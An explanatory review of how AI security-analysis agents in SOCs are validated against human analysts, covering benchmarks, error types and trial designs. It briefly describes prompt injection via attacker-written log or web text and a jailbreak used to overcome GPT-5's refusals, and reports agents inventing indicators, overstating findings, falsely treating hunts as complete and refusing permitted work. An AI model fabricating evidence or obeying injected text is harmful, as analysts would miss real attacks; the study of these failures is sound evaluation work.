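# Validating AI-Generated Security Analysis Against Manual Analysis

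## What is being validated, and against what?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack and responds when it finds one. Language models now do part of this work in some SOCs, from explaining an unfamiliar command to carrying out a whole investigation. Validating such an investigation means checking it before anyone relies on it, usually by comparing it with manual analysis, in which a person investigates the raw evidence without the AI's conclusions.

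### From alert to verdict

A SOC monitors a stream of records about logins, network connections, programs started, and files changed. Sensors and servers send these records to a central store, the security information and event management system (SIEM), where detection rules search them. When a rule matches, the system raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack. The alert is a true positive if the activity is malicious and a false positive if it is harmless.

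Many false positives involve no malfunction. For example, a rule for detecting port scanning will correctly fire on the company's own scheduled vulnerability scan. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call such cases "benign triggers" in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. An analyst can dismiss them only after checking the local context. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) point out in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that researchers disagree about whether benign triggers are false positives. They count as false positives here because the activity was harmless.

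Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts working at large scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. The base rate is the share of all alerts, before any investigation, that concern real attacks. If 10 alerts in 10,000 concern real attacks, the base rate is 0.1 per cent, and someone who closed all 10,000 unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

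*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes the common division of analysts into three tiers: tier 1 does triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats. Triage is the first decision on an alert, to close it as harmless or to investigate further. Escalating a harmless alert takes some of a colleague's time, but nobody may ever look again at an alert that tier 1 closes by mistake. A completed investigation ends in a verdict, usually malicious or benign, though analysts sometimes leave a case as uncertain.

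In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe the manual work firsthand, having taken jobs as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. A typical ticket (the record that tracks one alert) is for a campus machine that contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst collects the logs of the connection and looks up the address, domain or file on reputation services such as VirusTotal, which pools the results of dozens of scanning engines. The analyst must also find out whose machine it was. The SIEM gives an internal address, but the network assigns these addresses temporarily, so the analyst searches the lease records for the device that held the address at that minute, and then the registration records for its owner. The analyst then makes a decision and writes a report with the evidence attached. The researchers worked eight tickets by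 hand, and each took between nine and eighteen minutes.

### The same work done by an agent

An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools in a loop to complete a task. The model receives the alert and standing instructions, reasons about what information is missing, and issues a tool call. A tool call is one request to a tool, such as a log query, with its arguments and the result returned. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model repeats these steps until it has enough information to write a report or reaches a limit. The ordered record of prompts, tool calls, results and messages is the trace, also called the transcript or tool execution path.

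One ticket that Banstola and colleagues gave their agent concerned a campus machine in contact with rt-guard.com, a domain that the detection signature linked to a backdoor. The agent first searched the network logs for the connection, then checked VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain and none flagged its IP address. With three more calls, it found the machine's internal address, its hardware address and hostname, and its owner. In its report, the agent concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. It also called the domain a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor, which overstates the evidence from one signature match and 17 detections out of 95.

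How much a reviewer has to check depends on what the system can access, and a chat assistant leaves the least to check. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or the firm's internal systems, so it worked only from its training and what analysts typed or pasted. Analysts mostly asked it to interpret commands and other low-level data or to improve their prose, and they made the decisions themselves. A reviewer can compare such an answer with the pasted text and has no tool calls to audit.

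A triage agent gathers its own evidence, so it can gather the wrong evidence or too little. The university agent, which its builders call the SOC AI Companion, has a fixed set of read-only tools. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a longer field study of the same system, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue that a run that goes wrong therefore results only in a wasted investigation. That is true of the agent's own actions, but an analyst who accepts a mistaken benign verdict misses an attack.

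Some agents can also carry out containment, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes this as normally tier-2 work for human analysts and proposes setting an AI system's autonomy tier by tier under human oversight. In the rt-guard.com case, the agent only advised isolating the machine, and an analyst could strike that advice from the report. If the agent had been able to isolate machines itself, it could have acted on the same conclusion and cut a user off before anyone read the report. Practitioners seem wary of letting models make even the decisions that come before containment. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs and have used language models. Most valued the models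 for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

### Output, trace and text

A reviewer has three things to check: the output, the trace, and the text that the model read.

The output consists of a verdict, the factual claims that support it, and recommendations. Each can be right or wrong independently of the others, and analysts treat them separately. In the field study, Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts on 108 live tickets with the reports that analysts filed. Analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets, but their verdict matched the draft's on only 72. They kept its recommendation on 74 tickets, and on the others they often deleted the recommendation but kept the agent's evidence.

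The trace shows the source, if any, of each claim. On one of the 108 tickets, the draft named a specific subdomain as a suspicious indicator. The name was plausible for that kind of alert, but the model had made it up; it appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. It looked like an indicator from a real lookup, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from.

The model read much more than the analyst's request. It also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the workflow and the layout of the report, which analysts at the university could rewrite themselves. And it read everything the tools returned, including log lines, file names, web pages and the contents of emails, some of which an attacker can write. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, such as a claim inside a web request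 that the security team has already approved the traffic. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed to their interviewees, who kept raising it anyway. Because a reviewer who finds such text may not know who wrote it or why, the broader term "suspicious prompt" is useful for any text in a model's input that may be intended to misuse the model or change its conclusions.

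Text can also mislead a model by accident. One alert at the university flagged a Windows computer for contacting a harmless service that returns a machine's public IP address. Password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert's reference section linked to the VirusTotal page of one sample as documentation. The Companion's draft described that malware as if it were on the computer, even though the same draft stated that no matching process events had turned up there.

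A good output does not guarantee a good trace, or vice versa. In a hypothetical alert, a finance laptop, FIN-22, opened a remote-support session through an outside server at 10:14. Suppose an intruder was behind the session, using a technician's stolen password.

In one run, the agent mistakenly queries the logs for FIN-12, a different laptop. The results show a burst of failed logins by an employee who had forgotten a password. The agent's report cites them as the start of the attack and gives a verdict of malicious. The verdict is correct, but this evidence comes from the wrong laptop, and a colleague who follows the report will examine that laptop first.

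In another run, every query names FIN-22 and covers the right minutes. The support program carries a valid signature, the server belongs to its vendor, and the account belongs to a technician who often helps the finance department. The report states all this accurately and returns a verdict of benign. The verdict is wrong because the one record that would have exposed the intruder, a login to the support vendor's website from another country, is in a log that the SOC does not collect. A reviewer who rechecked each step against the same logs would probably have agreed with the verdict.

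### Manual analysis as a reference

Human analysts can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC and asked them to decide whether each was a true or false alarm and explain why. The decision was correct in 83 per cent of the answers, but only 39 per cent of the explanations gave the actual root cause. The study covered a small group at a single European SOC, but it gives reason to include evidence as well as verdicts in a manual reference.

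Tier-1 work can also vary greatly between analysts and rests mainly on tacit knowledge, according to Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) in *‘Give Me Structure’*. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment in which five junior analysts in a commercial SOC thought aloud through 400 investigations, with two analysts taking each of 200 alerts. Their process differed by analyst and by type of alert, and they often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. They were interns with about three months' experience, so the finding may not apply to senior staff. Thurner and colleagues describe how tiredness from hours spent on false positives also raises the risk of overlooking a real threat.

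An investigator's detection rate is the share of real attacks judged malicious, and the rejection rate is the share of harmless alerts judged benign. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, reports that tier-2 analysts working under time pressure have a detection rate of 85 to 90 per cent and a rejection rate of 70 to 80 per cent. These figures are rough because the paper attributes them loosely to operational data rather than to a controlled trial. If they are accurate, experienced analysts miss at least one real attack in ten under these conditions.

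For these reasons, agreement with an analyst is different from correctness. An AI agrees with an analyst when both reach the same verdict. A verdict is correct when it matches the ground truth, which is the answer used to score it, known from a staged attack or settled by experts. If an agent and an analyst both miss the intruder on FIN-22, they agree, but both are wrong. Some automation is designed to agree with analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts. Such a system can learn analysts' mistakes as well as their skill.

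Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The verdicts differed on 36 tickets in the field study. In 29 of them, one of the two verdicts was "uncertain". In the other seven, the Companion's draft verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven, the password-stealer case, a clear error by the agent and the other six judgement calls. Five of those six depended on how much weight to give the outside address's clean reputation when a signature had marked the traffic as malicious. In four of those five, the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic. The researchers warn that their table of verdicts is "not a confusion matrix", meaning that it does not count right and wrong answers.

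Sometimes the analyst knows more than the agent. The Companion marked 15 alerts about one kind of network tunnel as uncertain in its drafts, and analysts closed them as benign because students at the university routinely set up such tunnels. The agent could not have learned this from any of its tools. However, the analysts could see the agent's draft when they wrote their reports, so those reports are not strictly manual analysis, and the 67 per cent agreement on verdicts may be higher than if the analysts had worked independently.

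Measuring correctness requires cases with known answers, and real attacks are too rare to supply many, so researchers stage them. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposed injecting synthetic attacks into a working SOC to measure its performance. The 400-investigation experiment used the same approach, replaying ten attacks into the sensors to produce 22 of its 200 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and matched the resulting alerts to a list of annotated attack events, which they kept hidden from the agents under test. This produced 225 attack-related alerts and 1,022 benign ones. They counted any alert that matched nothing on the list as benign, so attack events missing from the list would cause errors in the ground truth.

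Even when an attack is staged, someone has to decide what counts as the right answer. In that benchmark, 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts came from an attacker searching a web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, and dismissing any of them counted as a miss. At the SOC where Kersten and colleagues ran the think-aloud experiment, the rules required analysts to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines and escalate successful ones. An analyst trained there might well close many of the same alerts, and would be right under that SOC's rules.

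## How often is AI security analysis wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates for AI investigations vary widely. An agent missed 3 per cent of staged attacks in one benchmark, while the best model in another missed 96 per cent of malicious log records. These results are compatible because the agents started with different information and the researchers counted different things.

### Judging an alert

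The low figure comes from *SIR-Bench*, an incident-response test that Amazon Web Services (AWS) published in April 2026. It has 794 staged cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless. AWS engineers started from 129 patterns in their own incident records. A language model varied details such as resource names, regions and techniques, and the engineers rejected about 15 per cent of the variations because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. For each attack, the engineers' software builds a matching cloud environment and attacks it from a separate account, so that CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests made to a cloud account, records the activity as it would a real intrusion. The harmless cases are legitimate activity that looks like an attack, such as an administrator's routine work or a storage bucket that its owner made public on purpose.

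AWS ran its own agent, built on an unnamed model, on every case. The agent investigated each alert and returned a verdict. On average over ten runs, it detected 97.1 per cent of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4 per cent of the harmless alerts, wrongly calling 85 of them malicious. The paper's rates for tier-2 analysts come from operational data on other cases, so they do not show how a person would have done on this test. Those data also omit attacks that nobody noticed, which would make the analysts' detection rate look too high.

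Attacks make up 60 per cent of the benchmark, far more than in a working SOC. If the agent had the same error rates on 10,000 alerts, only 10 of which were attacks, it would catch nearly all the attacks but also flag about 2,660 harmless alerts as malicious.

A correct verdict does not prove that the agent investigated anything. Suppose an alert flags the use of a server's credentials from an outside address. Such alerts are usually real, so an agent could repeat the alert in its report and answer "malicious" without running a useful query. The AWS team calls this alert parroting. A proper investigation would establish which other accounts the intruder entered, which storage buckets they read and where they sent the data.

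To tell the two apart, engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation of each case should produce. They marked a finding as novel if it was not in the alert and the agent could reach it only by querying tools. Novel coverage is the share of these novel findings that appear in the agent's report. For attack cases, it was 41.9 per cent, with an average of 5.67 novel findings per case. The agent reached the right verdict on nearly every attack, but its reports left out more than half of the novel findings the engineers expected.

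Software checks whether a report contains an expected finding by comparing the wording using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score above 0.42 counts as a match. The engineers chose this threshold because it gave the highest agreement with their own decisions, 91.3 per cent. A sentence with the right wording and the wrong IP address might still count as a match. Coverage also measures only how many of the expected findings a report contains, so a report could include all of them alongside several false statements and still get full coverage.

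Some of the paper's published totals do not match its results by attack type. The table compares each total with the average across the four attack categories, weighted by number of cases.

| Measure in *SIR-Bench* | Published total | Implied by the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Harmless alerts rejected | 73.4% | 68.6% |
| Novel findings covered | 41.9% | 33.9% |
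| Attack cases with 3 or more novel findings | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Attack cases with 5 or more novel findings | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| Attack cases with 7 or more novel findings | 47.4% | 31.2% |

The published share of cases with five or more findings is higher than the share with three or more, which is impossible because every case in the first group is also in the second. The overall coverage of 41.9 per cent equals the score of the best category, unauthorised access. It cannot be an average of all four categories, because the other three scored between 18.0 and 35.7 per cent. The detection rate is still reliable, but the rejection rate could be anywhere from 69 to 73 per cent, and coverage is probably closer to a third.

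Other systems raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the systems of a large technology company and had a language model review alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 log events and some context about the people and machines involved. An alert was closed if the model judged it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. The model removed 90 per cent of the false positives it was given, but it also closed every alert about 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. The simulated attacks left faint traces in several systems, none conclusive alone, which probably made a benign reading more plausible than in AWS's cases. The study has a single author and uses simulated data, but it is a good reason not to assume that 97 per cent detection carries over to another agent or another set of alerts.

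A triage score also leaves out attacks that never raise an alert. In the pipeline that Canale recommends, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and left the rest to the model. In three simulated environments, the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but the whole pipeline caught only 61 per cent of attacks because earlier stages had lost the others. In three new environments, the model wrongly closed four attacks.

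### Searching without an alert

Threat hunting is the search for intrusions that triggered no alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on this task. In each run, an agent used SQL to search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had to submit the exact timestamps of the malicious ones. The database contained an attack campaign assembled from recordings of real attack techniques, with the times shifted and the names changed. The researchers derived the answer key from detection rules written in Sigma, a shared format for such rules, so the scores depend on how well those rules identify the attacks.

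The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious records on average, and no run of any model found them all. The 3.8 per cent figure does not show what share of the model's flags were right or how many false flags an analyst would have had to sort through.

The researchers also scored the models by tactic. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, a tactic is an aim such as stealing credentials or avoiding detection. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious activity under every tactic, which the researchers consider the minimum for unsupervised work in a SOC. Opus 4.6 found at least half on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not do so on any.

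A later round covered 11 models, and again none passed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Opus 4.6 had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49 per cent of the flags, at an average cost of $17.98 per run. Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44 per cent for $0.19. The 11 models included the newer Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, but Opus 4.6 still came first.

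Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, claims in its announcement that the best model found 46 per cent of the attack evidence per tactic. That figure comes from the coverage score and is easy to confuse with the 4.49 per cent. One action by an attacker can leave many log records, so an agent can presumably find some trace of a tactic while flagging very few of the individual records. Simbian has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI agents to SOCs and argues in the announcement that models need the kind of surrounding software it makes. It claims 95 per cent accuracy in customers' environments but describes no test behind that number.

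### Why the scores are so far apart

An alert helps an agent a great deal because it usually includes a machine or account, an activity and a time, so the agent knows where to query first. The hunting agents received a threat briefing, according to Black Hat MEA, but had to decide for themselves what to look for among tens of thousands of mostly harmless records. They also ran in a simple loop of reasoning and queries, whereas AWS tested a purpose-built agent.

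The unit of scoring matters at least as much. If an attack leaves 200 malicious records, a triage agent that finds one decisive record and answers "malicious" gets full marks for the case, while a hunting agent that flags only that record scores 0.5 per cent. A triage agent can also gain detections by calling doubtful cases malicious, though this lowers its rejection rate. Novel coverage in *SIR-Bench* is a fairer comparison with hunting than the detection rate, because it also measures how much of the attack the agent uncovered.

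Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, measured how much existing alerts help. They ran eight multi-stage attacks in the cloud systems of a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs and alerts. They used this data to build a graph linking each alert to the accounts, addresses and files involved, and had a language model turn paths through the graph into questions. Each question describes one alert and asks for a fact attached to another, such as an account's identifier. The agent must trace the connection between the two alerts by querying the database.

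A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last finding before the solution, 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average on the 589 test questions, 0.606, so at most 61 per cent of its answers were correct.

Wu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, an older model, with different data in the database. It averaged 0.260 with both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 without the alerts, and 0.459 without the raw logs. The researchers expected some of the improvement without raw logs, since they had built the questions from the alert tables. Still, a hunting agent has to search noisy logs without alerts, the condition in which GPT-4o scored lowest.

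Some of the difficulty lies in querying the database rather than in security itself. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated strongly with the score (0.86). An agent that misunderstands a database's layout cannot investigate well, even if it knows a lot about attacks.

The wording of a question can also guide an agent. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, whose main part has 25 incidents and 229 questions from sites that train junior analysts. The evidence includes network captures, copies of computer memory, malicious documents and phishing emails. Many of the original questions gave away part of the answer. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" assumes that somebody scanned the network, so the researchers rewrote it to ask first whether there was any evidence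 of scanning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models. It answered an average of 81.7 per cent of the questions in each incident correctly, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7 per cent and got every question right in 5. An incident has about nine questions, so a model that gets four out of five right will usually make at least one mistake. If mistakes were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have got every question right in about four incidents, but it did so in eight because mistakes tend to cluster. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network capture will also fail the later questions about that PDF.

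GPT-5's score on network captures fell from 88 to 75 per cent when Jajodia and colleagues gave it all the questions about an incident at once instead of the usual one at a time. Results also depended heavily on the material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered every question about reconnaissance, such as port scans, but only a third of those in the one hard memory case.

These scores may be too high for two reasons. First, solutions to the training exercises are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers reworded the cases to reduce this risk. They also tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions. Second, GPT-5 refused to complete some scenarios until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, so a SOC using the model normally might get refusals.

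Models have also improved quickly. On SIABench, GPT-4o averaged 58 per cent and GPT-5 averaged 81 per cent. On the questions from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 0.293 and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606. An error rate measured on an older model may therefore be too high for its successors, but newer models are not always better, since Opus 4.7 failed to beat Opus 4.6 at threat hunting.

### Kinds of error

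The documented mistakes in AI security analysis fall mostly into five kinds: missed evidence, overstated claims, invented facts, missing local context, and inconsistent answers across repeated runs. One report can contain several of them.

An agent can miss evidence that it has full access to. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised servers, along with the alerts and scan results from each server's security software. On one server, the attacker had guessed a password, installed a cryptocurrency miner, and used three system features to keep access. If someone deleted the miner but missed one of these features, the miner might soon be running again.

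The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 per cent averaged over finding problems and planning repairs, and no model found and fixed everything on any server. The models reliably found what the alerts pointed to but were much weaker at searching the disk for intrusions that had raised no alert. On average they scored 75.4 per cent for detecting what the researchers call intrusion entities, but 58.8 per cent for persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an attacker keep access. Every model was worse at planning repairs than at finding problems, often because it proposed the obvious first fix and omitted the rest. Three language models graded the results against 280 checkpoints written by security experts, so the scores may include grading errors.

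Some evidence is missing because it was never logged. CloudTrail does not record what programs do inside a server. In the malicious-file cases of *SIR-Bench*, where that activity matters most, the agent covered only 18.0 per cent of the novel findings. The missing data limits how much a more careful agent could have raised that figure, and it would also limit a reviewer working from the same log.

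An overclaim goes further than the evidence allows. The university agent did this when it called rt-guard.com a "confirmed" control server. In SIABench, weaker models looking for a port scanner picked the IP address with the most packets, though many harmless machines also send a lot of traffic. Stronger models looked for one machine trying many ports, which is the sign of a scan. The busiest address may sometimes be the scanner, and then checking the answer against a key would not reveal the unsound reasoning.

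An AI agent can also overstate how complete its investigation was. According to Black Hat MEA, Simbian observed that some models treated a hunt as complete and stopped making progress while they still had queries available. A report from such a run may read as if the agent had found the whole attack.

An invented fact has no source in the evidence, like the subdomain that the university agent made up on a live ticket. Jajodia and colleagues saw models fabricate answers and even make up simulated results. Fabrication was among the three main causes of failure for OpenAI's o3-mini and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed mostly through wrong commands and earlier mistakes that spoiled later answers. Fabrication was not among their main causes of failure, but they may still have invented some facts.

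A wrong answer is harder to notice than no answer. GPT-4o failed on 45 per cent of the SIABench questions, but in more than half of those failures it gave no answer, which a reviewer would see immediately. GPT-5 failed on only 19 per cent, but about three-quarters of its failures were confident wrong answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the proportion was a little under two-thirds.

Missing local context is a different problem, because the agent may read every record correctly and still lack information about what is normal for the organisation. For example, a less cautious agent could have raised 15 false alarms about the students' network tunnels at the university. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how often this happens. AWS's agent rejected 82.7 per cent of the harmless misconfiguration alerts but only 47.8 per cent of the harmless malicious-file alerts, and the AWS team attributes the weaker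 result to limited logs. AWS also designed its harmless cases so that an investigation would find clear evidence of benign intent. In a real SOC, the only evidence may be what a colleague remembers, so missing context probably causes more errors there than in the benchmark.

An agent can also give different answers to the same question. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Most scores varied little, but GPT-4o's varied more on medium and hard tasks. The models did not always choose the same commands for similar questions, and an early wrong command could change everything that followed.

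The same variation appears when an agent is allowed to retry. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to three attempts at each question and kept the best, which raised its average score from 0.354 to 0.563. The average could rise that much only if attempts at the same question often had different results. The researchers chose the best attempt using an answer key, which a SOC would not have.

Stable averages can hide verdicts that change from run to run. Over the ten runs of *SIR-Bench*, the scores had standard deviations of only 1 to 3 percentage points. But an agent could miss 14 attacks in every run, a different 14 each time, and its detection rate would not change. To find out whether this is happening, a team has to rerun individual cases and compare the verdicts.

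Retraining a model can change its answers much more. Canale started with a small triage model that wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the models from all six training runs did worse, wrongly closing between 43 and 86 per cent of those alerts. A team that retrains its model therefore needs to measure its error rates again, including on attacks that were not in the training data.

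## How should an AI investigation be compared with a manual one?

Published error rates come from other teams' agents and alerts, so a team that wants to know how its own agent compares with its analysts has to run the comparison itself. It can do this in three ways, each prone to a different kind of error: one analyst can work the same case with and without the agent, separate groups of analysts can work the same cases under different conditions, or the agent can run silently on live alerts while analysts work as usual.

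### The same case, worked twice

Working each case twice keeps differences between cases from skewing the comparison, since an easy ticket is easy both times. But on the second pass, the analyst already remembers which machine was involved, which log holds the evidence and probably what the verdict was.

The eight tickets that Banstola and colleagues worked by hand at the University of South Florida were half of a timing experiment, published in February 2026. The researchers also worked each ticket with the SOC AI Companion. They alternated the order, so four tickets began with the manual pass and four with the AI pass. They reported that AI assistance cut the time per ticket by about 40 per cent on average. Their published times look different when grouped by order:

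| Order | Tickets | Average by hand | Average with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 15.9 min | 6.9 min | 56% |
| AI first | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10.4 min | 10.0 min | 4% |
| All | 1 to 8 | 13.1 min | 8.5 min | 36% |

The 36 per cent saving is calculated from total minutes. Averaging the percentage savings on the eight tickets gives 30 per cent. The published figure matches the average for the seven tickets other than Ticket 6, the only one that took longer with AI assistance.

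When the manual pass came first, the analyst used what they had just learned in the AI pass, so the 56 per cent reflects both the agent's help and the analyst's memory. In the reverse order, memory sped up the manual pass and hid most of the agent's contribution. If familiarity with a ticket saves the same number of minutes in either order, the agent saved about 4.7 minutes per ticket and familiarity saved about 4.3.

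Alternating the order balances this effect but does not remove it, and with only four tickets in each order, one unusual ticket can skew the result. Ticket 6 contained network data that basic decoders could not read. The researcher worked out how to decode it during the AI-assisted pass, which took 14 minutes 47 seconds, and then reused that knowledge in the manual pass, which took 10 minutes 21 seconds. Banstola and colleagues attribute the result to the order and argue that it would have reversed if the manual pass had come first. That is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to the four tickets on which the order favoured the AI. Without Ticket 6, the saving on AI-first tickets rises to 19 per cent, still far below 56 per cent.

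Memory of a ticket cannot affect the first pass through it. First passes averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with AI, or 37 per cent less. However, the manual and AI first passes covered different tickets, and four tickets in each group are too few to rule out that the manual ones were harder.

The researchers acknowledge that eight tickets is a small sample and that the people who built the tool also tested it, which they call an inherent bias. The experiment also measured how long the work took but not whether the verdicts were correct, so a quick wrong verdict would count as time saved. This matters because the agent called at least one harmless ticket malicious until an analyst told it to examine the traffic.

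A team can avoid the memory problem by giving each person different cases in the two conditions. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes this design with 44 programmers in four groups. Each programmer did one task with Copilot, a coding assistant, and a different task without AI. The order and the task done with Copilot varied across groups. In a SOC, half the analysts would investigate ticket A with the agent and ticket B by hand, and the other half would do the reverse. Differences in difficulty between the tickets would then largely cancel out. Some carry-over would remain, because an analyst who has just watched an agent search a log may use the same approach by hand.

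### Separate groups of analysts

In a randomised trial, analysts are assigned at random to work with or without the agent. With enough analysts, the two groups should be about equally skilled. The comparison can still be biased if the groups have unequal training or tools, or if people in one group give up more often.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a trial of this kind. The alliance, a non-profit industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to two groups. One used an investigation agent made by Dropzone AI, and the other used AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, two established security tools. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and one about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts. The Dropzone group finished the storage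 alert 45 per cent faster and the login alert 61 per cent faster.

The alliance also announced that this group was 22 to 29 per cent more accurate, meaning that more of its members correctly decided whether the alert needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the scores as 97 per cent with AI and 68 per cent by hand on the storage alert, and 85 and 63 per cent on the login alert. These are gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), a press summary of the full report, gives the manual scores as 86 and 81 per cent, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The announced gains match the alliance's own figures, but the discrepancy is large enough that a buyer should ask which manual scores are right.

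The 148 participants all investigated the same two alerts, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of alert. The alliance also chose escalated alerts, which require a person to confirm a malicious finding. If both alerts required action, an agent that always recommended action would have scored 100 per cent.

Investigations were also less complete for the login alert than for the storage alert, by 29 per cent in the manual group and 16 per cent in the Dropzone group. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes this to fatigue, which it believes the AI reduced. But everyone seems to have investigated the login alert second, and it may just have been harder, since the Dropzone group's accuracy also fell on it. Varying the order of the alerts would have helped separate the two explanations.

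Dropzone has an obvious interest in the result. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the company is a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on the content, and the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Yet the press release presents the report as coming from both organisations. On its download page for the study, *Beyond the Hype*, Dropzone promises "No vendor spin" and claims that 94 per cent of "skeptical" analysts became advocates of AI. But the alliance found that 94 per cent of Dropzone users viewed AI more positively afterwards, and participants had started out favourable, at 8.3 out of 10.

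Microsoft has run several trials of its own security assistant, Security Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 149 novices and 147 security professionals. Half of each group used Microsoft's Defender software with Copilot, and half used Defender alone. Participants analysed an attacker's scripts, answered questions about the incident, chose responses and wrote a summary. Professionals with Copilot scored 7 per cent higher on the multiple-choice questions and worked 23 per cent faster at equal accuracy, but they were 26 per cent slower at choosing a response. The researchers think this was because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

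To compare times "at equal accuracy", the researchers estimated how long the control group, which worked without Copilot, would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. A direct comparison would have made manual work look faster than it was, because many novices in the control group seem to have given up and guessed, which takes very little time.

They also excluded people who scored worse than random guessing, and such choices can affect the result. The white paper reports a 35 per cent gain in accuracy for novices, while Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, gives 44 per cent for the same trial. According to the white paper, the team revised its exclusion rules after an early draft, which may explain the difference. A team running its own trial should set its exclusion rules before it sees any results.

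Users' own estimates of time saved are a poor substitute for a control group. The novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer. In their later field study, Banstola and colleagues estimated that the Companion saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of their time. They measured how long work took with the Companion but relied on analysts' reports of how long it took manually, so the true saving could be quite different.

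A newer Microsoft trial separates the effect of an agent's email ordering from that of its verdicts and explanations. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious at the top, along with its verdicts and explanations. The remaining 59 saw the same order without the verdicts or explanations, and did not know that an AI was involved. Apart from chance, any difference between these last two groups must come from the verdicts and explanations.

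The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono drew from, so he created some by attaching false verdicts and plausible justifications to real emails. He needed these errors to test whether analysts follow the agent when it is wrong. Analysts often did follow it when it called a phishing email harmless.

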